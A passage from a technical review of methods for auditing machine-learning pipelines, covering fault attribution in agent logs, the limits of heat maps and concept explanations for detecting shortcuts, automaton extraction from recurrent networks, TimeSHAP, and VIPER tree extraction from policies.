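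Both tests used a small local model instead of the ones the systems' developers had used. A stronger model might discriminate better in OCR-APT, but it would not change RiskTagger's mapping. The main audit is also small, with five samples from the judge per case and only one pipeline examined in depth. The 94% was measured on that pipeline with those 120 cases, so it is weak evidence of how often rules outweigh language models elsewhere.

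### Checking consistency

*SETA* (Chowdhury and D'Souza, 2026) locates faults by changing the system's input instead of switching off components. The auditor does not need correct answers, only conditions that each component's output should meet when the input changes in a harmless way. For example, adding artificial fog to a photograph should not make an object detector find new objects or change the labels and positions of those it still finds. The auditor runs the system on the original and altered inputs, records every component's output, and counts a failure whenever a component breaks one of its conditions.

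A component's contribution is the fraction of these failures in which it broke a condition. The method divides each contribution by their sum to get that component's share of the blame. If a detector breaks a condition in 80 of 100 failures and a classifier does so in 40, the detector gets 2/3 of the blame and the classifier 1/3. The published algorithm also adds to a component's count when the altered input causes the component to run unexpectedly or not at all.

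Chowdhury and D'Souza tried this on a vision system for railway maintenance vehicles, in which a detector finds objects and passes some of them to specialised classifiers. In fog, the detector scored 0.45, the speed-sign classifier 0.30 and the main-signal classifier 0.10. By the method's formula, the scores for each kind of distortion should add up to 1, but the published totals range from about 0.1 to 1.05, so the scores may be closer to error rates than to shares of blame. In another test, on three image classifiers that vote, the method estimated each one's accuracy to within two percentage points. It ranked a custom network as the weakest, but a standard network's measured accuracy was 0.16 points lower.

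Chowdhury and D'Souza acknowledge that their scores show correlation, not causation. If fog makes the detector crop a speed sign badly and the classifier then misreads it, both components break their conditions, although a better crop might have been enough to prevent the misreading. To test this, an auditor would have to rerun the classifier on the original crop, an intervention of the kind Chaughule and colleagues use. SETA also checks for consistency rather than correctness, so an override that flags the same innocent customers every time would pass every check and could receive no blame. The method is better suited to finding fragile components than to finding the one that decided a case.

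### Asking a language model to read the log

Another approach, which takes less work, is to give a language model the record of a failed run and ask which component was at fault. Researchers have mostly tried this on agents, which are language models that carry out a task in many steps, often using tools and exchanging messages. In 2025, Zhang, Yin and colleagues collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems and marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. According to Chaughule and colleagues, language models identified the agent in at most 53.5% of cases and the step in 14.2%.

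Newer models have not improved much on their own. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, gave three 2026 models whole logs from the same benchmark, Who&When. The models identified about 62% of the agents but only 15% to 18% of the steps. The best of the three identified 72.3% of the agents and 52.7% of the steps when it followed a more structured procedure, in which it mapped which steps used the results of earlier ones, then traced how each suspicious step affected what followed before choosing an agent and a step.

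The same procedure located 80.3% of the faulty steps in 300 text logs from a newer benchmark, *Who&When Pro*. The benchmark's 12,326 failed runs come from replaying the start of a successful run exactly and then planting one error, so the faulty step is known. But planted errors can leave clues that have nothing to do with diagnosis. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple word-based classifier that scored each step on its own. In two of the benchmark's systems, it found the faulty step in 95% to 100% of runs.

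In one of those systems, the agent's written reasoning almost always stopped at the planted error. Xu and Gao trained language models on the benchmark's labels, and these models scored nearly 100%. Their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when the researchers added plausible reasoning after the error, while models without this training lost at most 9. Deng and colleagues did not train their models on the labels, so this shortcut probably does not explain their 80.3%. Still, an auditor who buys a log-reading tool because of such a score would need to know how its developer trained it.

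### Rerunning the failure

Even an accurate reader of a log can only infer what would have happened if a step had been different. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that a finished log is not enough to tell a cause of failure from something that merely accompanied it. They want anyone who blames an earlier event to restore the system to that point, change the event and rerun the system, or to use an estimator that has been checked against such reruns.

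*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) scores a language model's diagnosis of a failure by testing whether the fix it proposes works. The model reads an agent's failed run in the back office of a simulated online shop and proposes one replacement action. The researchers restore the shop to the moment before that step, substitute the action and let the original agent continue five times. Because an agent sometimes succeeds on a second attempt without help, they also run it five times with its original action and subtract that success rate. On 62 repeated failures, the best of 13 models raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points, although its lead over the others was not statistically reliable. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model. The score counts any repair that works, even one made at a later step than the original mistake.

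Reruns are evidence only if the restored system behaves like the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools failed at random, then compared restored copies with the original run as it continued. The copies diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when the failure rate was 5%, and in 20 states when it was 20%. The copies always agreed with each other, so comparing them would not have revealed the problem. The saved states had left out the system's position in its sequence of random numbers, and restoring that position made all 24 match.

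Chaughule and colleagues also could not always reproduce their language models' replies after a server restart, even with the same random seed. Their credit figures are averages over repeated samples, so reruns must produce each outcome about as often as the original system did, but individual runs need not match. To show that a particular component caused one recorded decision, an auditor needs the recorded outputs themselves. Their records include the gate's result only when it cancelled a flag, so they had to calculate responsibility for every value the missing result could have had and report a range.

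## How far do the methods work for deep networks that read images?

Images are harder to audit than a risk score. An auditor can change a score from 0.1 to 0.9 and rerun the component that reads it, because the score is a single number with a known meaning. A grey-scale X-ray of 299 by 299 pixels has 89,401 inputs, and none of them stands for a bone, a tumour or anything else a doctor would name. Feature attribution can at best locate the evidence the network used. If it gives high scores to the pixels along the edge of a wrist bone, the auditor can't tell from the scores whether the network responded to the bone's shape, its brightness or the grain of the picture.

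Some evidence is spread across the whole image. Suppose one hospital's scanner produces slightly blurred images, and that hospital treats the sickest patients. A network trained on its images can learn to associate blur with disease. Because blur is a relation between neighbouring pixels all over the image, an attribution can only give each pixel a small share of the credit, and a reader would probably not notice that the network relies on blur.

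Researchers use the terms spurious signal and shortcut for a feature like this, which predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with the task. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes several cases, including networks that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph and pneumonia by markers specific to a hospital. Test data often contain the same signals, so a network that relies on them looks accurate until someone uses it elsewhere.

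### How heat maps are made

A heat map is a feature attribution drawn over an image. Most heat maps start from the gradient ∂S/∂x, the slope of the network's score S for a class, such as "fracture", with respect to each pixel of the image x. Raw gradients tend to look noisy, and researchers have proposed many refinements.

- SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many copies of the image, each with different random noise added.
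- Gradient × input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. Integrated gradients work similarly, often with an all-black image as the reference.
- Guided backpropagation alters the calculation itself. Software works out a gradient backwards, layer by layer, and this method replaces negative values with zero along the way. The result is no longer the gradient of the network's output.
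- Grad-CAM stops at the last convolutional layer, where each unit summarises a patch of the image, and produces a coarse map. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies that map by the one from guided backpropagation to add detail.

All of these methods need white-box access. An auditor with only query access can cover one patch of the image at a time and record how much the output changes.

### Scrambling the weights

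The crisp outline of a bird in a heat map could come from the photograph and not from the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a test for this. They made a heat map from a trained network, replaced the weights of the top layer with random numbers, and made the map again. They repeated this layer by layer, working down until the whole network was random. A network's weights hold everything it has learned, so a map that explains the network should change as random numbers replace them.

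Randomizing the networks' weights changed the gradient and Grad-CAM maps, but the maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM stayed the same even when every weight was random. This held for all the networks and data sets in the experiment. The unchanged maps also looked very similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that involves no learning.

With integrated gradients and gradient × input, the bird was still recognisable after the researchers had scrambled several layers, and mostly the same pixels had the largest scores. But the signs of the scores lost all relation to the original almost at once. Adebayo and colleagues think the image dominates the product in these methods. Because black pixels get a score of zero, the shape of a white digit on a black background appears in the map whatever the weights are.

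Networks trained on data with shuffled labels memorised more than 95% of the training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. Guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of handwritten digits.

Failing the test is more informative than passing it. A method whose maps ignore the weights cannot help debug a network, but a meaningless pattern that depended on the weights would pass. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome also depends on the images and the task, so a method that fails in one setting can pass in another. It used pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the label, and guided backpropagation passed by highlighting the right object. Researchers still use the original test on new designs, as in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

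### Explanations by named concepts

Readers of a heat map have to work out what the highlighted pixels mean, whereas concept-based explanations start from a meaningful concept. The best-known method is TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), from 2018. For example, an auditor could use it to test a suspicion that a network relies on a hospital's name tag to estimate age from X-rays of hands.

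1. The auditor collects some images with the tag and some without it.
2. The auditor runs them through the network and records the activations at one layer.
3. The auditor fits a linear classifier that separates the two sets of activations. Its weights form a vector v, which points in the direction that activations move when a tag is present.
4. For each image of a given class, the auditor calculates ∇S(h) · v, where h stands for the activations. This is how fast the class score S would rise if the activations moved slightly in the direction of v. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which it is positive.

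TCAV's result is about a concept, here "the tag", rather than a patch of pixels, and in principle the concept could have no location, as with blur. But the auditor has to think of the concept first and then find pictures of it, so TCAV can't reveal the network's use of a concept that nobody has tested.

The vector may also represent something other than the concept it is named after. *Probing the Probes* (2025) shows that the classifiers in step 3 often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on features that only tend to appear alongside the concept. If all the tagged X-rays came from a children's ward, v might partly represent small hands.

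Other concept methods also have problems. *Hide and Seek* (2026) trained networks on images with an artificial shortcut and made the shortcut more common in steps. The networks came to rely less on the real content of the images, so scores for real concepts should have fallen along with accuracy on clean images. For one version of PCBM, a method that fits a readable surrogate to concept scores, the correlation between the scores for real concepts and accuracy on clean images should have been strongly positive, but it was −0.84 on photographs of faces. The scores rose sharply at the point where accuracy on clean images had collapsed.

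### Signals the user does not know about

Many demonstrations that explanations can expose a shortcut come from researchers who already suspected the shortcut. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) examined whether explanations can do this when the user has no such suspicion. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and recognise ten breeds of dog. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class.

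They then checked that the networks had learned the signal. They took images that lacked the signal and that a network did not assign to the planted class, added the signal, and counted how often the network switched to that class. They called a model spurious if it switched more than 85% of the time, and normal if the rate was below 10% for every signal and every class.

The experiment covered three kinds of explanation: heat maps, TCAV, and a ranking of the training images by how much each influenced the network's error on a given image. The researchers scored how alike two heat maps looked, with 0.2 to 0.4 meaning weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. The table gives the results for hand X-rays.

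| Maps compared | Gradient, tag | Gradient, blur | Guided backpropagation, tag | Guided backpropagation, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious model on images with the signal, and an ideal map of the signal alone | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.81 | 0.13 |
| Spurious and normal models, both on ordinary images | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Spurious and normal models, both on images with the signal | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.51 |

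The first row represents a user who knows the signal and looks at images that contain it. The maps located the tag fairly well, but not the blur.

The second row represents a user who doesn't know the signal and has only ordinary images. A high number is bad here, because the spurious model's maps then look like a normal model's and nothing alerts the user. Guided backpropagation did badly with the tag. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the other methods also fail to reveal an unknown tag, although 0.37 is only weak similarity by their scale. The conclusion is still plausible, because two normal models trained separately might differ as much, and a user with a single network has no normal model to compare it with.

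The heat maps also raised false alarms. The researchers added the tag to images and applied the explanation methods to normal models, whose predictions the tag hardly ever changed. On the dog photographs, the gradient maps of the normal models had a similarity of 0.76 to an ideal map of the tag alone, compared with 0.71 for the spurious models, which did rely on the tag. A highlighted tag was therefore not evidence that the network used it.

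TCAV raised fewer false alarms. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but did poorly on the blur. When they tested only anatomical concepts, such as the wrist and finger joints, the scores did not distinguish spurious models from normal ones. They also tried finding concepts automatically by cutting images into segments, but this isolated the tag in only 25% of the images and did not work for stripes or blur.

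The ranking of training images revealed a spurious signal only if the user chose a test image that contained it. The ranking could also be misleading, because a common check of its quality, the number of top-ranked training images in the same class as the test image, gave better results when the model relied on a spurious signal.

Finally, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned some of them about possible spurious signals. People who got no warning gave the spurious model a median rating of 4 if they saw no explanation and 3 if they saw any of the three kinds. Explanations made them more doubtful, but not enough to reject the model. Among those who were warned, only the TCAV users rejected it, with a median rating of 2.

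### Replacing the reader with a classifier

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, objected that these measures are hard to interpret and can't be compared across kinds of explanation. In a toy example with simple shapes, heat maps of pure noise scored 0.965 for similarity to the ideal map, where a perfect map scored 1. A high similarity score may therefore mean little without a baseline.

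Their own measure replaces the human reader with a classifier. For each planted signal, they trained 100 spurious and 100 clean networks. They used explanations from 70 of each to train the classifier to tell the two kinds apart, then tested it on explanations from the remaining 60. The classifier's accuracy is the explainer divergence score, and 50% means the explanations did not help it distinguish the networks. The table shows the results on two sets of artificial images, dSprites and 3dshapes.

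| Explanation | dSprites: square | dSprites: stripe | dSprites: noise | 3dshapes: square | 3dshapes: stripe | 3dshapes: noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat maps (integrated gradients) | 80% | 83% | 72% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Influential training images | 89% | 88% | 80% | 68% | 87% | 70% |
| Concepts | 72% | 71% | 74% | 60% | 72% | 57% |

Heat maps could reveal the noise signal even though it covered the whole image. On 3dshapes, the classifier was at least 98% accurate even with images that did not contain the signal and belonged to other classes. A person would see nothing wrong in those heat maps.

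The classifier learned from 140 labelled networks, half of them with the same planted signal. An auditor with one deployed network and no idea of its shortcut has no such training set. The classifier may also have detected other effects of training on altered images. In the toy example, perfect heat maps contained no clue when an image had no stripe and belonged to another class, and the classifier's accuracy was 49%. With real heat maps of such images from dSprites, its accuracy was 69%, so those maps must have contained some other clue. Cardozo and colleagues agree that people often can't see this information, and they call for new techniques to extract it. Their result therefore revises the claim about what explanations contain, but not the claim about what users can do with them.

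### Recent tests on medical images

Newer experiments confirm that a plausible heat map can be wrong, and they have also revealed problems in the tests used to evaluate heat maps. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) compares seven heat-map methods on a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans. A vision transformer divides images into patches and uses weights called attention to combine information from them. In an ablation test, the researchers removed the most highlighted patches first and scored each method by the network's remaining confidence, so lower scores are better.

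When patches were removed by painting them black, the best method scored 0.346 and a random order scored 0.355. When the patches were cut out of the attention calculation instead, the best method scored 0.336 and a random order scored 0.512. The black was darker than anything in the real scans, which probably disrupted the network whichever patches it covered. An auditor who used only black patches might have concluded that none of the heat maps was useful. Grad-CAM was one of the two best methods throughout. In a scan with a malignant tumour, every method that explains a particular class highlighted the tumour, although the methods' scores differed substantially. The network was right on only 57% of test scans, so the ranking may not hold for more accurate networks.

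In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested models that answer written questions about chest X-rays. They covered each patch of an image in turn and recorded how the answer changed. For three versions of one model and for a model from another family, the correlation between the attention a patch received and the effect of covering it was between −0.05 and −0.17. Another model had a positive correlation, but it gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time. On another data set, the correlations for the three versions were about 0.06.

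As a control, the researchers applied Grad-CAM to two ordinary X-ray classifiers. The resulting maps matched radiologists' outlines better than shuffled maps did. For one classifier, though, only 21% of the map fell inside the outlines, about the same as for the best question-answering model. The study is therefore strong evidence against the attention maps but weaker evidence that Grad-CAM is reliable.

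A radiologist's outline shows where the disease is, but the model may have used a different part of the image. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) therefore keeps only the X-rays for which editing the outlined region changes the model's answer. If a heat map misses the region on one of these X-rays, it has missed something the model used.

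To find shortcuts without inspecting heat maps one by one, SpRAy (2019) groups thousands of them into clusters, so that a recurring pattern such as a highlighted corner stands out. Delzer and Bender found that it struggled when features were complex or when very few images broke the link between the shortcut and the label. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) points out that audits based on attribution can also hide shortcuts that change position or appear in only some images.

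*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) presents OSCAR, a method that can handle signals people cannot see. Suppose an auditor suspects that a network for diagnosing Alzheimer's disease from brain scans uses the patient's sex as a shortcut. The auditor trains a second network to make the diagnosis from data balanced by sex, and a third to predict sex. For each network, the auditor ranks brain regions by their typical attribution across the test set. If the audited network's ranking is unusually close to the sex predictor's, the audited network may be using the same features.

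This partly overcomes the limit found in 2022. The auditor still has to choose sex as the attribute to test and needs training data that record it, but doesn't have to know what sex looks like in a brain scan. The evidence is a correlation between rankings, so it supports a suspicion but doesn't prove that sex changed any diagnosis.

### When the image network comes first

Suppose a mortgage lender uses a network to rate the condition of houses from photographs. A tree model combines the rating with the applicant's finances, and a rule declines any house rated below 40 out of 100. An auditor could work back through the trees to estimate how much each pixel contributed, as Chen and colleagues did with handwritten digits. The heat map might highlight the roof, but it would not show whether the network had responded to missing tiles or to the grey sky behind them.

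The condition rating is a better place to start because it is a number with a known meaning. The auditor can change it and rerun the trees and the rule without altering any photographs. If few decisions change, a shortcut in the image network does little harm in this pipeline. This test is harder when the network passes on numbers with no known meaning, as the digit network did.

An auditor can test the whole pipeline for a particular shortcut with the check that Adebayo and colleagues used on their planted signals. If the auditor suspects that the network favours photographs with a certain estate agent's logo, they can add the logo to 1,000 other photographs and count how many final decisions change. Changing an input to see whether the output changes is called a counterfactual edit, and it needs only query access. It works equally well for blur or brightness, which heat maps handle badly.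 Counting final decisions also takes account of the threshold, since an extra 3 points would matter to a house rated 38 but might make no difference to one rated 70.

The auditor still has to think of testing the logo. Heat maps can suggest candidates, but experts have to review large sets of them by hand, as *RoentMod* (2025) notes. That paper uses edited chest X-rays to find shortcuts. Asking who takes the photographs, and with what equipment, may be quicker. The auditor should also remove the logo from photographs that already have it, because a pasted logo, like the black patches on the MRI scans, could affect the network just by looking unlike anything in its training data.

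## How far do they work for components that remember or act over time?

The image network in the mortgage example always gives the same photograph the same rating. A recurrent network can respond differently to the same input, because its output also depends on earlier inputs. A policy adds a further complication, because its actions affect its later inputs.

### Turning a recurrent network into a state machine

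A recurrent network stores its running summary of a sequence as a list of numbers, often hundreds of them. An auditor can try to replace the network with a readable model called a finite automaton, which has a fixed number of states. The automaton starts in one state and reads a string of symbols, using a table to find its next state after each symbol. It accepts or rejects the string depending on its final state.

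*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) used L*, a 1987 algorithm that learns from two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether the network accepts a particular string. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed automaton matches the network on every string and, if it doesn't, returns a counterexample, a string on which they differ.

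One network had learned to accept a string of 0s and 1s if the number of 0s minus the number of 1s is divisible by three, and L* could recover this rule.

1. The network accepts the empty string and rejects "0" and "1". The automaton therefore needs an accepting state, A, and a rejecting state, B.
2. The network rejects "00" and accepts "01". Nothing so far distinguishes "0" from "1", so L* assumes that both lead to B. In its proposed automaton, a 0 in state B changes nothing and a 1 leads back to A.
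3. The equivalence query returns "11", which the automaton accepts and the network rejects.
4. Adding a 1 to "0" gives a string that the network accepts, but adding a 1 to "1" gives one that it rejects. The two strings must therefore lead to different states, so L* creates state C for "1". A few more membership queries complete the table.

| State | Result if the string ends here | Next state after 0 | Next state after 1 |
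|---|---|---|---|
| A (start) | Accept | B | C |
| B | Reject | C | A |
| C | Reject | A | B |

The auditor still has to work out what the states mean. In this example, they represent the remainders 0, 1 and 2 from dividing the difference by three.

The equivalence query is the difficult step, because nobody can test infinitely many strings. Weiss and colleagues approximate it with a second, rougher automaton, which they build by grouping the network's internal states. They explore the two automata in parallel. When the automata conflict, they run the relevant strings through the network to find either a counterexample for L* or a reason to split one of the groups. This step needs white-box access, whereas membership queries need only query access.

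Every counterexample is a real difference between the automaton and the network, but agreement between the two automata doesn't prove that either matches the network. In the example above, the extracted automaton follows the rule perfectly, but the network was right on 99.94% of a set of check strings, so the two disagree on the remaining 0.06%.

### Where automata break down

In Weiss and colleagues' first test, the method recovered all seven simple languages in under two seconds each. It did less well when the network had learned something that a small automaton cannot represent. The researchers trained networks to recognise balanced brackets, which no finite automaton can fully do because it requires counting without an upper limit. Each proposed automaton handled brackets up to some depth of nesting, and each counterexample increased that depth by one. The search reached a depth of eight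 within its 400-second limit, but only two or three when the researchers looked for counterexamples by random sampling instead.

Another network had learned to recognise simple email addresses and made no mistakes on 40,000 training examples or 2,000 test examples. Within seconds, the method found that the network accepted "25.net", which is not an email address. After about three minutes, L* proposed an automaton with 134 states, whose accuracy on the training examples was close to chance, and the next refinement did not finish within the time limit. L* has no tolerance for noise, so it adds states to represent every irregularity in the network's behaviour. For some networks, it produced automata with more than 30,000 states.

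An automaton of that size is too large to serve as an explanation, but the counterexamples are useful to an auditor. Anyone can submit "25.net" to the network and confirm the error, even if the extraction never finishes. Random sampling found no errors in the email network in the same amount of time.

L* also requires a finite set of symbols. To use it on three years of account movements, an auditor would have to sort the amounts into categories, such as "paid in full" and "missed", and choose a typical value for each. The automaton would then describe how the network treats sequences of those typical values, which may differ from how it treats real accounts.

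### Which past event counted

Feature attribution doesn't require a finite set of symbols. But if an auditor applies SHAP only to the latest input and leaves the network's running summary of earlier inputs unchanged, the latest input gets all the credit. *TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) instead scores the contribution of each past event, which it removes by replacing all the event's values with averages from the training data. It can also remove one feature from every event, or a single value from a single event. The method needs only query access to the network.

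They tested the method on a recurrent network that looks for stolen bank accounts in a history of logins, payments and changes to account settings. The median history that the network flagged had about 139 events, so exact Shapley values would have required around 2¹³⁹ combinations. TimeSHAP reduces the number by grouping old events. It splits the history into an old block and a new block, and calculates the old block's credit from four runs of the network:

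credit(old) = ½[f(old, new) − f(–, new)] + ½[f(old, –) − f(–, –)]

A dash stands for a block that the method has replaced with averages. The method starts with only the latest event in the new block and moves the split back one event at a time. It stops when the old block's credit is below a limit (0.025 in most of the tests), then treats the whole old block as one player.

Grouping reduced the median number of players to 14 and raised the share of histories short enough for an exact calculation from 10% to 58%. The remaining scores were still unstable. Over ten repeated runs, their standard deviation was 0.98 times their average, down from 1.71 times without grouping.

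A small total for the old block can also include large effects that cancel out. If an old password change added 0.2 to the fraud score and an old identity check subtracted 0.2, the method would group both events as unimportant. An auditor can check for this by removing a few of the older events one at a time.

On average, the latest event accounted for 41% of the score. In one history of 286 events with a score of 0.84, the current payment contributed only 0.001, while a change to the account settings four events earlier contributed 0.48. A login and a payment followed that change, a familiar pattern in stolen accounts that an explanation of the current payment alone would have missed.

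The customer's age also received a high attribution. Bento and colleagues later audited the network for bias and found that it wrongly flagged older customers more often. The attribution was a good reason to investigate age, but it could not establish the disparity, because false positive rates depend on which accounts thieves had taken over.

### Telling the moment from the variable

Fraud analysts recognised the patterns that TimeSHAP highlighted, but a plausible pattern may not be the one the network used. Baer (2026) notes that which moments drove a prediction is rarely known in real data, and presents *xaitimesynth*, a software package that generates artificial series with a signal at a known place. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) uses the same approach, adding a short pattern such as a sine wave to random noise. A network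 that classifies these series accurately must be using something inside the pattern, but it may need only part of it. A method that correctly highlights that part could then receive a lower score for missing the rest.

*Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (2020) compared many attribution methods on artificial time series, using recurrent networks and other designs. The methods generally did not reliably identify which inputs mattered at which times, mainly because they did not separate the importance of a moment from the importance of a variable. In an account history with ten variables a month, for example, a method might identify the right month but assign importance to all ten variables. Scoring each moment first, and then the variables within it, improved the results substantially.

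TimeSHAP uses a related shortcut to score single values. It finds the most important events and the most important features separately, then scores only the values where they meet. Bento and colleagues assume that the most important values lie there. This can fail if a feature raises the model's output in one event and lowers it in another, because the feature's total importance may then be too small for it to be selected. If an explanation highlights one value in one month, the auditor can change that value and rerun the whole sequence to see whether the output changes.

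### Copying a policy

An auditor could fit a surrogate tree to records of what a policy does. But when the tree runs on its own, its first mistake may lead to a situation that the policy never gets into, so the records contain no example of what to do there.

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, address this with a method called VIPER.

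1. Run the original policy and record each situation and the action it chose.
2. Draw a sample from all the records so far, favouring situations in which a wrong action would be costly.
3. Fit a decision tree to the sample.
4. Run the tree, and record what the original would have done in each situation that the tree reaches.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the tree that performs best in testing.

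An earlier method, DAGGER, already included step 4. VIPER adds the weighting in step 2. The weight of a situation s is

w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

where Q(s, a) is the total reward to expect after taking action a and then following the original policy, and V(s) is the reward to expect from following the original throughout. Suppose a collections policy expects to recover $100 from one late payer by phoning, $98 by writing and $97 by waiting. The weight is 3. If waiting would bring in only $10 from another late payer, the weight there is 90, and that case is 30 times as likely to appear in the sample.

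The auditor therefore needs the policy's estimates of future reward, or at least the probability it gives each action, as well as its choices. The auditor also needs somewhere safe to run the unfinished trees. A bank would need a simulator, because it couldn't let them contact real customers.

### Why agreement per step misleads

Suppose a tree agrees with a policy on 99% of steps, each run lasts 200 steps, and the errors are independent. The chance that a run contains no deviation is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. For 90% of runs to contain no deviation, the tree would have to agree on about 99.95% of steps. Real errors are usually not independent. One deviation may lead to unfamiliar situations where the tree makes more errors, or it may make no difference.

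Bastani and colleagues give an example in which ranking two copies of a policy by how often they agree with the original puts the worse one first. A corridor has a large prize through a side exit near its left end and a slightly smaller prize at its right end. The original policy walks left and takes the exit. A copy that always walks left agrees with the original in every situation but one, yet it misses the exit and earns nothing. A copy that always walks right earns nearly as much as the original, even though it disagrees with it almost everywhere.

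They also prove a limit on how much worse a copy can do. Let J be a policy's expected cost (its total reward with the sign reversed), T the number of steps, and ε the average weighted error in training. With enough rounds, the procedure very probably produces a copy for which

J(copy) ≤ J(original) + Tε + a small remainder

The comparable limit for DAGGER multiplies Tε by the largest loss a single mistake can cause, which can grow with T. The proof covers a general version of the method but not VIPER itself, because the usual way of fitting decision trees doesn't meet the proof's conditions. The evidence that the method works for trees is experimental.

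The corridor also shows a drawback for audits, since the copy that always walks right can stand in for the original but describes its behavior very poorly. VIPER weights states by how much the choice of action affects the reward, and an auditor may care about something else. If phoning and writing recover the same amount and no other action does worse, the weight is zero, and the tree may not show that the policy phones older customers and writes to younger ones.

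### Perfect scores and a missed ball

The trees that VIPER extracted earned nearly as much as the original networks in four tasks.

| Task | Original's return | Tree's return | Nodes in tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong (the Atari game) | 21 | 21 | 769 |
| Simplified Pong | 250 | 250 | 31 |
| Cart-pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart) | 200 | 200 | 3 |
| Half-cheetah (a running robot in simulation) | 4,189 | 4,014 | 9,757 |

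A tree's nodes are its questions and its leaves, so the cart-pole tree contains a single question. DAGGER needed a tree of 7,967 nodes to get a perfect score in Pong. The Pong network takes images as input, but its tree takes seven numbers, such as the ball's position and speed, so the tree cannot show which parts of the image the network used.

Later comparisons are less favorable to VIPER. The cart-pole runs lasted at most 200 steps, and *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) found that VIPER's trees scored 457 to 480 on a harder version with 500 steps. It also reports that, for trees small enough to read, VIPER's weighting performs no better than DAGGER. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) supports the finding that VIPER's trees are much smaller than DAGGER's, but shows that better combinations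 of size and performance exist. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that the extracted tree performs badly if no tree can approximate the original well.

Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly because software can prove things about them. In simplified Pong, the ball bounces around a box and the player loses if it reaches the bottom away from the paddle. They tried to prove that a ball starting in the upper half always returns there within a fixed time, which would mean that the tree never loses. But the software found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the tree moved the paddle back and forth and could miss, even though it had scored perfectly in 50 test games. They fixed the fault in two ways, by adding a question to the tree or by lengthening the paddle, and in both cases the software then proved that the tree never loses.

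The proof does not apply to the original network. The researchers confirmed that the network did not have this fault, but they could not tell whether it had others. The proof would help a bank that replaced its policy with the repaired tree, but not an auditor examining a policy that stays in use.

Proofs about a tree also depend on the model of its environment. Bastani and colleagues proved that the pole in cart-pole stays up for the first ten steps, but their proof uses a simplified linear model of the physics.

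### Editing the game to test a heat map

An auditor can also try to explain the original policy directly. Researchers have often used heat maps to do this for policies that take images as input. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found 11 papers that made a total of 46 claims about game-playing agents based on heat maps. Only three of the claims had support from a more direct experiment.

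They tested three such claims themselves, using versions of two Atari games that let them change the game's state and not just the pixels. The edited screens were therefore ones the game could draw, unlike an image with a grey patch over part of it.

- In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Heat maps often highlight a gap in the wall, and people have concluded that agents learn to aim at such tunnels. When the researchers moved the bricks sideways, the heat on the tunnel weakened in one direction and strengthened in the other, so it depended on the tunnel's location.
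- In Amidar, a maze game, the heat map highlighted the displayed score. The researchers froze the score, reset it, randomised it or made it count down. Every edit changed how much the agent earned, usually because it died early, but the heat on the score hardly changed.
- Enemies in Amidar seemed to light up as they came close. Across 1,000 frames, the correlation between heat and distance was weak, between −0.30 and 0.12 for the five enemies. When the researchers moved the enemies, it was between −0.06 and 0.04.

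The score experiment is the most useful for an auditor. Editing the score established that the agent's play depended on it, though the agent should have been able to ignore it. The heat map had suggested this dependence but could not show which changes to the score would harm the agent's play. The Breakout result is weaker evidence about the agent because the researchers measured the heat on the map, not where the agent sent the ball. It discredits the heat map as evidence that the agent aims the ball, but doesn't settle whether it does.

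Atrey and colleagues conclude that heat maps are good for suggesting hypotheses, which someone then has to test. They studied one training method and two games, so their results don't show how often heat maps mislead elsewhere. They also warn that repeated edits would not work well on agents with memory, which can carry the effects of one edit into the next test. An auditor would have to restart a recurrent policy from the same saved state before each test.

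### Smaller trees

A person would struggle to read a decision tree with 769 nodes, though software can check it easily. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) extracted trees with at most 1,024 leaves from ten trained policies and then pruned them. Before pruning, the trees matched the original policies' returns in most tasks, with some large exceptions.

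| Task | Original's average return | Tree's average return |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole (500 steps) | 500 | 488 |
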